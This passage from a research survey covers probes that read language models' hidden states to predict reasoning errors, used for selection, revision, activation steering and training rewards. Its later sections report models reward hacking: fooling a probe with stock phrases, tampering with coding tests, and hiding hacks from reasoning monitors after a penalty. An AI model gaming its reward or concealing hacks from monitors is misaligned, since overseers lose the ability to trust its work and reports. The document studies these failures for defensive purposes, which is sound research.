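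These studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. Researchers could measure the effect of the labels with a single set of traces. They could train the same probe twice on hidden states from those traces, once including the steps after the first error and once leaving them out, and test both versions only on first errors and sound steps.

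## Using the score while the model is reasoning

When a probe detects a likely error, a system can stop the trace, restart it from an earlier step, ask the model to revise its work, or change the hidden states directly. It can also let several traces finish and use the scores to choose one. Yuan and colleagues tried selection, revision and two ways of changing hidden states. Their probe was good at predicting which answers would be wrong, but acting on its predictions hardly improved accuracy.

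### An accurate detector and a small sample

They trained linear probes on nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested five of the probes on 200 new competition problems. The best AUROC was 0.95, for Qwen2.5-3B, and the other four ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82, and the model's stated confidence had 0.67. The model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one trace, it multiplied a farm's daily milk production by 30 to get the total for a week and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance that the answer was wrong.

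These scores are for complete traces. From the first step alone, the probe reached 0.79 and the text classifier 0.59. Yuan and colleagues say that the first step gives 98% of full-trace performance, but the probe reached only 0.80 on full traces in that comparison, far below the 0.95 for the same model in the main test. The comparison covered 89 traces, so its figures are imprecise.

### Early errors or hard problems?

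A signal that appears before any written error could mean that the model has already gone wrong. It could also mean that the problem is hard. To separate the two, researchers can compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the usual AUROC as

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. If each problem has only one trace, λ is zero, and even a perfect AUROC says nothing about whether the probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

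Problem difficulty alone can produce high scores. Bulut predicted the outcomes of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces using only the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.87. He also recreated David's experiment with the first four tokens of reasoning. The probe reached 0.85 across problems but 0.50, which is chance, within the 22 problems that had enough successful and failed traces. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached at most 0.56. Most of its signal came from three problems, and in two of those the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

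Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, but only with the probe for complete traces. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and kept the 13 to 24 problems per model that had both right and wrong answers. On four models, wrong traces scored higher than right ones by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a wrong trace would outscore a right one for the same problem only 54% to 69% of the time. On a fifth model, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, right traces scored higher, but the difference was not significant.

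The complete traces therefore seem to contain some information beyond difficulty, but there is no similar evidence for the first step, where the 0.79 could come entirely from difficulty. The text classifier's weak result doesn't rule this out, because the classifier saw only the words of the first step, while the hidden state also reflects the whole problem.

Even a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question may be visible in the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question. A word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens did so in 75%.

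### Choosing among finished traces

Selection depends on ranking attempts at the same problem, so a probe that mostly detects problem difficulty will select poorly. Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) ran the same kind of test with 32 traces per factual question. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked 64 traces using their hidden states and took a majority vote among the 16 highest-ranked.

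| Study and task | Traces per problem | Chosen by hidden states | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics, 3B | 12 | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 12 | 70% | 75% | 91% |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, TriviaQA, 14B | 32 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, NQ-open, 14B | 32 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
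| Liang and colleagues, AIME 2024, 1.5B | 64 | 70.0%, with voting | 56.7% | – |

Majority vote is hard to beat when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose 5 of 12 traces give the right answer and the other seven all give different wrong ones. The vote picks the right answer, but a probe can fail by giving just one wrong trace too good a score. Voting does badly when the model rarely succeeds or keeps making the same mistake, so a probe has more room to improve on it in hard contests such as AIME.

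Training data probably matters too. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on one trace for each of 100 problems, so it had no examples of both right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Liang and colleagues drew 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong traces from a pool with 32 attempts per problem. They subtracted the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, to remove some of the information specific to the problem. They averaged these differences separately for right and wrong traces, and ranked new traces by how close their differences were to the average for right ones. ReProbe and SWIFT, which also improved selection, likewise learned from several traces per problem.

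The results disagree partly because researchers compare the probe with different baselines. ReProbe's gains of two to three points were over a single attempt. The probe of Yuan and colleagues also beat a single attempt on the smaller model, where a random choice among the 12 traces was right 56% of the time, but not on the larger one, where a random choice was right 72% of the time. *CLUE* reports a gain over majority vote, which is a stricter test, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four more solved.

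### When a revision is worth requesting

Asking a model to revise its answer can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. When Yuan and colleagues had the models revise every answer, accuracy fell from 60% to 57% on the smaller model and from 70% to 67% on the larger. Revising only the wrong answers raised accuracy by one percentage point on each model, but no real detector could identify the wrong answers perfectly.

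Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives how precise an alarm must be to justify a second attempt. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the second attempt repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that it damages. If a share π of the flagged answers is wrong, the average gain per flagged answer is

πR − (1 − π)D

which is positive only if π is greater than D/(R + D). The results for the smaller model imply that, per 100 problems, revision repaired about 1 of 40 wrong answers and damaged about 4 of 60 right ones. This gives R = 2.5% and D = 6.7%, so at least 73% of the flagged answers would have to be wrong. With R = 50% and D = 10%, 17% would be enough.

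Hegde measured these rates for Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,319 grade-school problems, using a text-based detector. It flagged 540 answers, 87.6% of them wrong. Second attempts repaired 58 of the 473 wrong answers and damaged 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight. With the same number of retries and the same repair rate, a perfect detector would have gained about 66 answers, or five percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained as much. The model is very old and solved only 28% of the problems on the first attempt. A current model would have quite different rates, but the formula would still apply.

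Telling the model what kind of mistake it made helped slightly. On 1,068 failed training problems, retries with examples chosen to fit the diagnosis succeeded 18.5% of the time, versus 15.1% without a diagnosis. This small difference is similar to the finding by Sleeman and colleagues that diagnosing students' algebra errors worked no better than reteaching. The diagnoses were nearly always right on the training problems but only 59% right on the test problems, where the repair rate fell to 12.3%.

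### Changing the hidden states

Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove the error signal while the model was writing, which researchers call activation steering. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

With α = 1, this removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. With α = 8, it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. The best result was a four-point gain on the 7-billion-parameter model at α = 8, but the smaller model did six points worse at the same setting.

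Yuan and colleagues used activation patching to copy a model's hidden states from correct reasoning traces into new attempts at the same problems. On the smaller model, accuracy fell from 65% to 35% when they replaced the original states with the copied ones, and to 0% when they used an equal mix of the two. On the larger model, accuracy stayed at 33% with replacement and fell to 7% with the equal mix. They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't be used to change it.

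These experiments don't establish that. The equal mix did more harm than full replacement on both models, so much of the damage probably came from combining states that don't fit together. Subtracting the error direction in the same test raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but those percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems.

A probe's weights may also be a poor guide to which parts of the hidden state to change. Suppose one entry of the hidden state contains an error signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so steering along its weights would change both entries, although only the first contains the error signal.

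### Right answers from failed traces

Two later studies got much more encouraging results from patching. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two models the same grade-school problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. They then copied a single hidden state from the reasoning run to the last token of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of problems with the reasoning prompt and 8.7% with the answer-only prompt. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of problems, including 205 of the 211 that the model had got wrong with reasoning.

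But the researchers tried every token at half of the layers, about 2,900 patches for a trace of average length, and used the known answer to find the ones that worked. In failed traces, only 12.6% of patches worked on average, so picking a patch at random would recover about one failure in eight. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the hidden state matters for most of them. But 2,900 ordinary retries per problem might also produce at least one right answer to most grade-school problems.

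The patches often worked by prompting the model to reason again. They succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model then wrote out a full solution, and 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer. In one failed trace, the model calculated how long some cat food would last without accounting for all three cats. A patch from the trace's thirteenth token made it write a new solution that included all three. It's hard to claim that the failed trace contained this solution, because the patch came from near the start of the trace and the model redid the calculation.

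In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had worked and subtracted half the average of those whose patches had failed. They then turned the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning, and it wrote 19 tokens per question instead of 197. Of the questions each model had got wrong with both prompts, Llama now answered 64% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 70% correctly.

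Finding each direction requires knowing the right answer to that question. Using a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left Llama at 46%, and training a model to predict the direction from the prompt has not helped so far. The result shows that a small change to a hidden state can lead to the right answer, but not how to find that change when the answer is unknown.

This is compatible with the failed patches of Yuan and colleagues because the studies were designed differently. Yuan and colleagues patched a reasoning run, where the new states had to fit with the rest of the reasoning, and measured how often a fixed procedure worked. The other two studies patched a prompt before the model had written anything, and used the answer key to choose what to insert.

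### Which failures can be rescued

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) tested which remedy suits which failure, using small models on code, grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The remedies were an ordinary retry, more randomness at one point in the trace, and mixing in the predictions of a version of the model from before its reasoning training. Mixing gives 70% weight to the current model's logits and 30% to the earlier model's. Suppose the current model gives a wrong token a logit of 3 and the right one 2, while the earlier model gives them 0 and 4. The mixed logits are 2.1 and 2.6, so the right token is now more likely.

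Of 1,423 failed problems, 43% needed only a retry and 20% stayed unsolved under every remedy. On the other 37%, a retry failed at least half the time and another remedy did better. To choose a remedy, the researchers used three statistics computed from the token probabilities in failed traces. One measured whether the two models disagreed throughout the trace or mainly at one point. They did not use hidden states.

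On that 37% of problems, their rule raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. On the rest it did 7.2 points worse than retrying, so its overall success rate was 37.3%, against 37.2% for always retrying. Part of the gain on the 37% arises because the researchers selected those problems by which remedies had worked. Choosing the best remedy for every problem after seeing the results would have given 51.4%, so better predictions could still raise the success rate a lot.

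Retries are more useful than the researchers' theory suggests. They rescued 39.6% of the problems that the researchers had classified as ones where the model ranks the wrong token first. In theory, a retry can't rescue these traces because resampling doesn't change the ranking, but in practice sampling still sometimes selects the second-ranked token.

### Stopping, restarting or revising

Whether to restart after an alarm depends on what the probe has detected. Suppose a model solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 30%. If the probe detects only difficulty, it will raise alarms on the hard problems, where a new attempt will succeed 30% of the time, no more often than finishing the current one. If it detects that this particular attempt has gone wrong, a new attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one. AUROC within problems is therefore more useful for deciding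 whether to restart.

A new attempt is also no use if the problem is beyond the model's ability. The final-answer probe of Subhnil and colleagues couldn't reliably detect such problems. Bulut shows a simple way to find out how common they are for a given model. He gave two small models new attempts with token limits rising from 1,024 to 8,192. Longer attempts were worthwhile for only one of them, which went from reliably solving none of a set of problems to reliably solving 79%. The other stayed at 10% to 12%.

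He also compared continuing a trace with starting again, with the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better on all nine problems where he could match the totals exactly, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. But he had chosen traces whose continuations usually succeeded, so a good detector would not have flagged them. The result is a reason to avoid false alarms, since restarting a sound trace wastes useful work.

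Going back to an earlier step would save some of that work, but it requires knowing how far to go. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of the Llama-2 failures had a correct beginning worth keeping. This is probably too low, because it counts only traces with a false equation after the first step. A trace can also begin correctly and then use the wrong operation without containing anything false. Even so, probes have not reliably located the decisive step, so the system has to guess. It should usually go back further than seems necessary, because repeating a few correct steps only uses more tokens, while keeping the faulty step can lead to a wrong answer.

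The decision also depends on whether a program can check the answer. Suppose a trace needs another 1,000 tokens and has a 30% chance of success, while a new attempt would take 4,000 tokens and have a 60% chance. With a checker, the system should finish the trace first, because it can still restart if the answer is wrong. Without a checker, it has to commit to an answer, so it should restart straight away.

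Stopping early when an answer is probably right avoids most of these difficulties. The probe Zhang and colleagues used for this only had to recognise a good answer the model had already produced, whereas restarting or revising also requires the model to produce a better one.

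## Using the score as a training reward

A model trained on a probe's score can learn to write traces that the probe wrongly accepts. Tiwari and colleagues' model similarly learned to earn full reward from a PRM by writing a single empty sentence. Using a probe adds another risk because training also changes the network whose hidden states the probe reads.

### Why a score can rise

Suppose training raises a probe's average correctness score from 0.5 to 0.9. The model may be reasoning better, or it may have learned to write text that the probe scores too highly. Or its hidden states may have changed so that the same text now gets a higher score.

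Researchers can tell these apart if they keep a frozen copy of the model from before training. They run each new trace through the current model and the copy, and apply the probe to both sets of hidden states. They also need an independent check of the traces, for example by a program or a human annotator.

| Cause of the higher score | Score on current states | Score on frozen states | Independent check |
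|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Rises | Rises | Improves |
| Text that exploits the probe's errors | Rises | Rises | Flat or worse |
| Changed hidden states | Rises | Flat | Flat or worse |

If a trace scores 0.9 on the current states and 0.6 on the frozen ones, the difference of 0.3 comes from changes inside the model. Such a gap isn't always a bad sign, since a model that has become better at recognising correct work might also represent it more clearly. Only the independent check can determine whether this has happened, and all three causes may be present in the same training run.

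Rewarding a high score can change the model's hidden states as well as its wording. Between updates, the model's weights are fixed and its hidden states depend only on the text, so two attempts can differ in score only if their wording differs. But each update that makes the high-scoring wording more likely also alters weights that shape the hidden states, and these side effects can add up over hundreds of updates.

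The independent check has to continue throughout training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded a coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A check made only at step 100 would have missed this decline.

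### A near-perfect probe as the only reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) uses the same probe to select answers and to train the model. The task is Countdown, in which a model has to combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target, using each number exactly once. For example, it can reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46 with 97 − 46 + 11. A program checks the equation and gives 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 if there is no readable answer.

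They began with a 500-million-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on worked examples, and trained it for 100 steps on the program's reward. They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. A probe on the model from before the 100 steps reached 0.90, so training on answers made correctness easier to read from the hidden state. The average AUROC within single problems was 0.93, so the probe was not just detecting which problems were hard. But by the end of the reasoning, the model has probably settled on an equation, which makes this probe's task easier than detecting an early mistake.

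The probe was very useful as long as the model stayed fixed. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. Stopping at the first attempt that scored above 0.95 gave 67.5% accuracy and took an average of 6.3 attempts. On the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, the model was right 98% of the time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

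Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward. The program still checked every answer, but they didn't use the results in training. One run started from the model that had been trained on answers, and the other started from the earlier model, which had been trained only on worked examples.

| Training step | Later model: probe | Later model: program | Earlier model: probe | Earlier model: program |
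|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

By the end, the probe rated nearly every answer as almost certainly right, but the program's score on the later model had fallen by 25 points. In a separate test that counted only the first answer in each attempt, accuracy fell from 55% to 24% on the later model and from 29% to 7% on the earlier one. Stopping early would have avoided these drops but gained almost nothing, since the program's score was only 0.01 higher at step 20 than at the start.

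Most of the rise seems to come from text that exploits the probe's errors. The researchers counted how many of seven stock features of careful reasoning each trace contained, such as "step by step", numbered steps or a word like "verified". Traces from the model trained on answers averaged 2.0 of these features, and the count was correlated with correctness (0.32). After the earlier model was trained on the probe's score, the average was 4.3, every trace had at least three, and the correlation dropped to 0.03. A typical trace now began with a promise of step-by-step analysis. One then gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target was 25.

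The probe had learned from traces in which a methodical style and a right answer tended to go together, so little in its training separated the two. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training a probe on right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, but they did not try it. The programming tutor's students also found a shortcut when they learned to pick whichever operator the skill meter had not yet ticked off.

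The evidence that the hidden states also changed is weaker. The researchers describe the model that supplied them as frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in every round, so it changed along with the model being trained. They tested for a change by pushing hidden states along the probe's direction. Before training on the probe, this had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. Afterwards, at one strength of push, accuracy was 25% with the probe's direction and 17% with a random one. They conclude that training partly turned the probe's direction into one that controls the model's behaviour.

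That conclusion rests on about 100 unfinished traces. The model got 24% right with no push, so most of the difference comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. At twice the strength, the probe's direction did worse than a random one.

### Keeping the program in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also combined the probe with the program in three ways. One was to multiply the two scores:

r = v × p

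where v is the program's score and p is the probe's. A right answer that the probe scores at 0.6 earns 0.6. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, even if the probe is certain that it is right. The model can still gain by making its right answers look better to the probe, but it can't gain by giving up on right answers.

They also used the probe as a filter. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and they trained it only on the four that the probe scored highest, using the program's reward.

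Both methods trained the earlier model for 100 steps, and each resulting model was tested on 500 problems. The first answer was right 61.1% of the time with the product and 59.8% with the filter, compared with 58.3% for the program's reward alone. Neither gain is significant when each problem counts only once, so the useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse. The filter also cut the average number of answers per attempt from 1.83 to 0.91. That average means at least 9% of attempts contained no complete answer, though the paper presents the drop as the model learning to commit early and get the answer right.

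The remaining method uses the probe in the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each attempt's reward. Normally, this is the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using the average probe score of the other attempts instead, so that attempt i among G attempts has the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ pⱼ, summed over every j except i

Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0 from the program, and the probe scores them 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45. The incorrect attempt that scored 0.9 has an advantage of 0 − (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = −0.45. It gains nothing from its high probe score because the calculation uses only the other attempts' probe scores. A poor probe would make training noisier but would not change the average update. This argument is sound in theory, but the researchers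 wrote the code without running the experiment, so they have no evidence that the method speeds up training or makes it more stable.

All three methods take their main reward from a program. Yeung and Ramaswamy think the methods matter most for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, but they seem better suited to problems with checkable answers. If p measured the soundness of the steps, the product would give a right answer reached through a false step a lower reward than one reached through valid steps, which an answer check can't do. Nobody tried this in these experiments, and the model could still learn to produce right answers with faulty steps that the probe misses.

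### Rewarding corrections with a frozen copy

Probe rewards worked much better in a study of factual claims, which no simple program can check. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained small probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's hidden states.

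The system works as follows:

1. One probe marks each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If that probability is high, the system asks the model, in a separate conversation, to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. The model writes a response, and a probe estimates the probability that it resolves the problem. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.
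4. The original model rates whether the response is readable and on topic. The reward is the product of these two ratings and the probe's score.

During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could raise its reward only through the text it wrote.

After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims) than the original model. For each flagged claim, it wrote 32 responses, took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct the claim, and used the probe to choose a response of the winning type. The table breaks down this reduction.

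| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Responses placed in an unfinished answer reduce false claims in the rest of it | 35 |
| Responses resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Only the 10 points come from the trained model on its own. The 35 points arise because a model writes more cautiously after reading its own retraction, even without this training. When the researchers monitored the original model in the same way and placed its responses in the answers, the reduction was about the same as the 31% from the trained model without responses placed in the answers. So roughly half of the 58% was available without any training on the probes' scores.

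Training improved the responses. The share that Gemini graded as resolving the problem rose for most of the 360 steps. On Countdown, by contrast, the independent measure fell as the reward rose. The system still caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and of those it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

Prasad and colleagues looked for several signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so there was little sign of the easiest hack, which is making fewer claims. In 1,000 comparisons, Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points. Selecting responses with the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's hidden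 states as on the original's, although this comparison covers a single training run.

These checks are good evidence against an obvious collapse but weaker evidence against subtle errors, because Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes may learn to reward such corrections, and the final test would count them as successes. The researchers audited some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

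They conclude that the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, and credit the frozen copy and the ratings of the text. They add that this could change with more training. The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't protect against text that exploits a probe's errors, which was the main problem on Countdown. The ratings for readability and relevance may have ruled out some of that text. The probes also scored short responses to one claim at a time, and were trained on both good and bad responses labelled by Gemini. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

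Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, whereas computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

### Probes on the model in training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probes that read the current hidden states of the model being trained. This needs no second copy of the model, so they consider it the most realistic setting for large training runs. The probes were meant to detect reward hacking rather than faulty reasoning. In one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model could pass coding problems by tampering with the tests. The model also answered without written reasoning, so the results apply only indirectly to probes for faulty steps.

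When the researchers penalised answers that the probe flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model first exploited mistakes that the probe had made from the start. After the hacking had become common, the model's hidden states shifted, and the probe's readings then became unreliable.

Dropping the flagged answers from training worked better than penalising them. The probe's readings stayed stable, presumably because the model no longer gained anything from a lower probe score. Some hacking continued, since answers that the probe missed still received full reward. Stronger penalties suppressed more of the hacking but also shifted the hidden states more, and the strongest sometimes left the model writing almost only wrong answers.

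A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made errors at random did better than real ones of similar accuracy. Suppose two probes each miss 10% of bad traces. The first misses them at random, so changing style won't help the model avoid detection, and the probe will go on catching 90%. The second probe's misses all share a feature that the model can learn to produce, so that probe may end up catching almost nothing. Both probes can have the same AUROC on ordinary traces, so developers can't use it to tell them apart.

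Wong and colleagues found no design that fully stopped the hacking without some loss of performance. Training on easier problems often helped, because the model could earn more of its reward without hacking.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

The written reasoning can become unreliable for the same reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model.

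According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty itself probably caused the change.

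If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement even though the total number of hacks rose.

A penalty on faulty steps could have a similar effect. Models often write that an earlier line was wrong and then fix it, and a monitor may score such a passage as faulty. If training penalises these passages, the model may stop reporting its mistakes without making fewer of them. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Researchers who want to keep using a probe to monitor a model have the same reason to keep the probe's score out of the reward.

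### Choosing how to use the score

Whether to use frozen or current hidden states depends on which failure is more worrying. A frozen copy prevents the model from raising its score by changing its hidden states, but it takes extra memory and a further pass over every trace. It may also become less accurate as the model's writing moves away from what the copy would have produced. Early evidence is fairly encouraging. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe, fitted before the model was trained on answers, still reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the trained model, compared with 0.98 for a new probe. Developers who use current hidden states can still periodically run a sample of traces through a frozen copy and measure the gap between the two scores.

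Using the score as a filter is safer than using it as a reward, but training still reinforces errors the probe misses. If 20 traces contain a faulty step and the filter removes 15, any of the remaining five that reach the right answer earn full reward, and traces like them become more common. The filter therefore works best when the probe misses few errors, even if it also discards many sound traces, because losing a sound trace wastes some computation while keeping a faulty one can teach the model to reason badly. Wong and colleagues likewise recommend setting monitors to catch more, even though this produces more false alarms.

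Retraining the probe can restore its accuracy after the model has changed, but this requires new labelled traces from the current model, which reduces the savings from using a probe. The model can also learn to exploit the new probe. In the study by Wong and colleagues, probes trained on examples of the exact behaviour were better at suppressing it, but the hidden states still shifted when these probes were used in new training runs. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* retrains its estimator of expected reward alongside the model, but it is closer to the baseline method, in which training does not reward the model for fooling the estimator.

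All of these designs need a check that is never used in the reward, and a small one may be affordable. At Prasad and colleagues' estimated prices, sending one response in a hundred to Gemini would cost about $3,400 over 300 training steps, nearly as much as all the probe rewards. The check should also be a different kind of test from the reward. Wong and colleagues found that answers that fooled one language model judge often fooled others not used in training, so a second judge may add little. If the reward scores reasoning steps, the check has to include steps from traces with right answers, because checking only final answers would miss a model that had learned to hide false steps in those traces.

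Even a separate check can become less reliable if developers use it to choose among training runs. If they try 20 versions and keep the one that scores best, they may pick the one whose faults the check misses. A final set of human-labelled traces, used only once, would guard against this.
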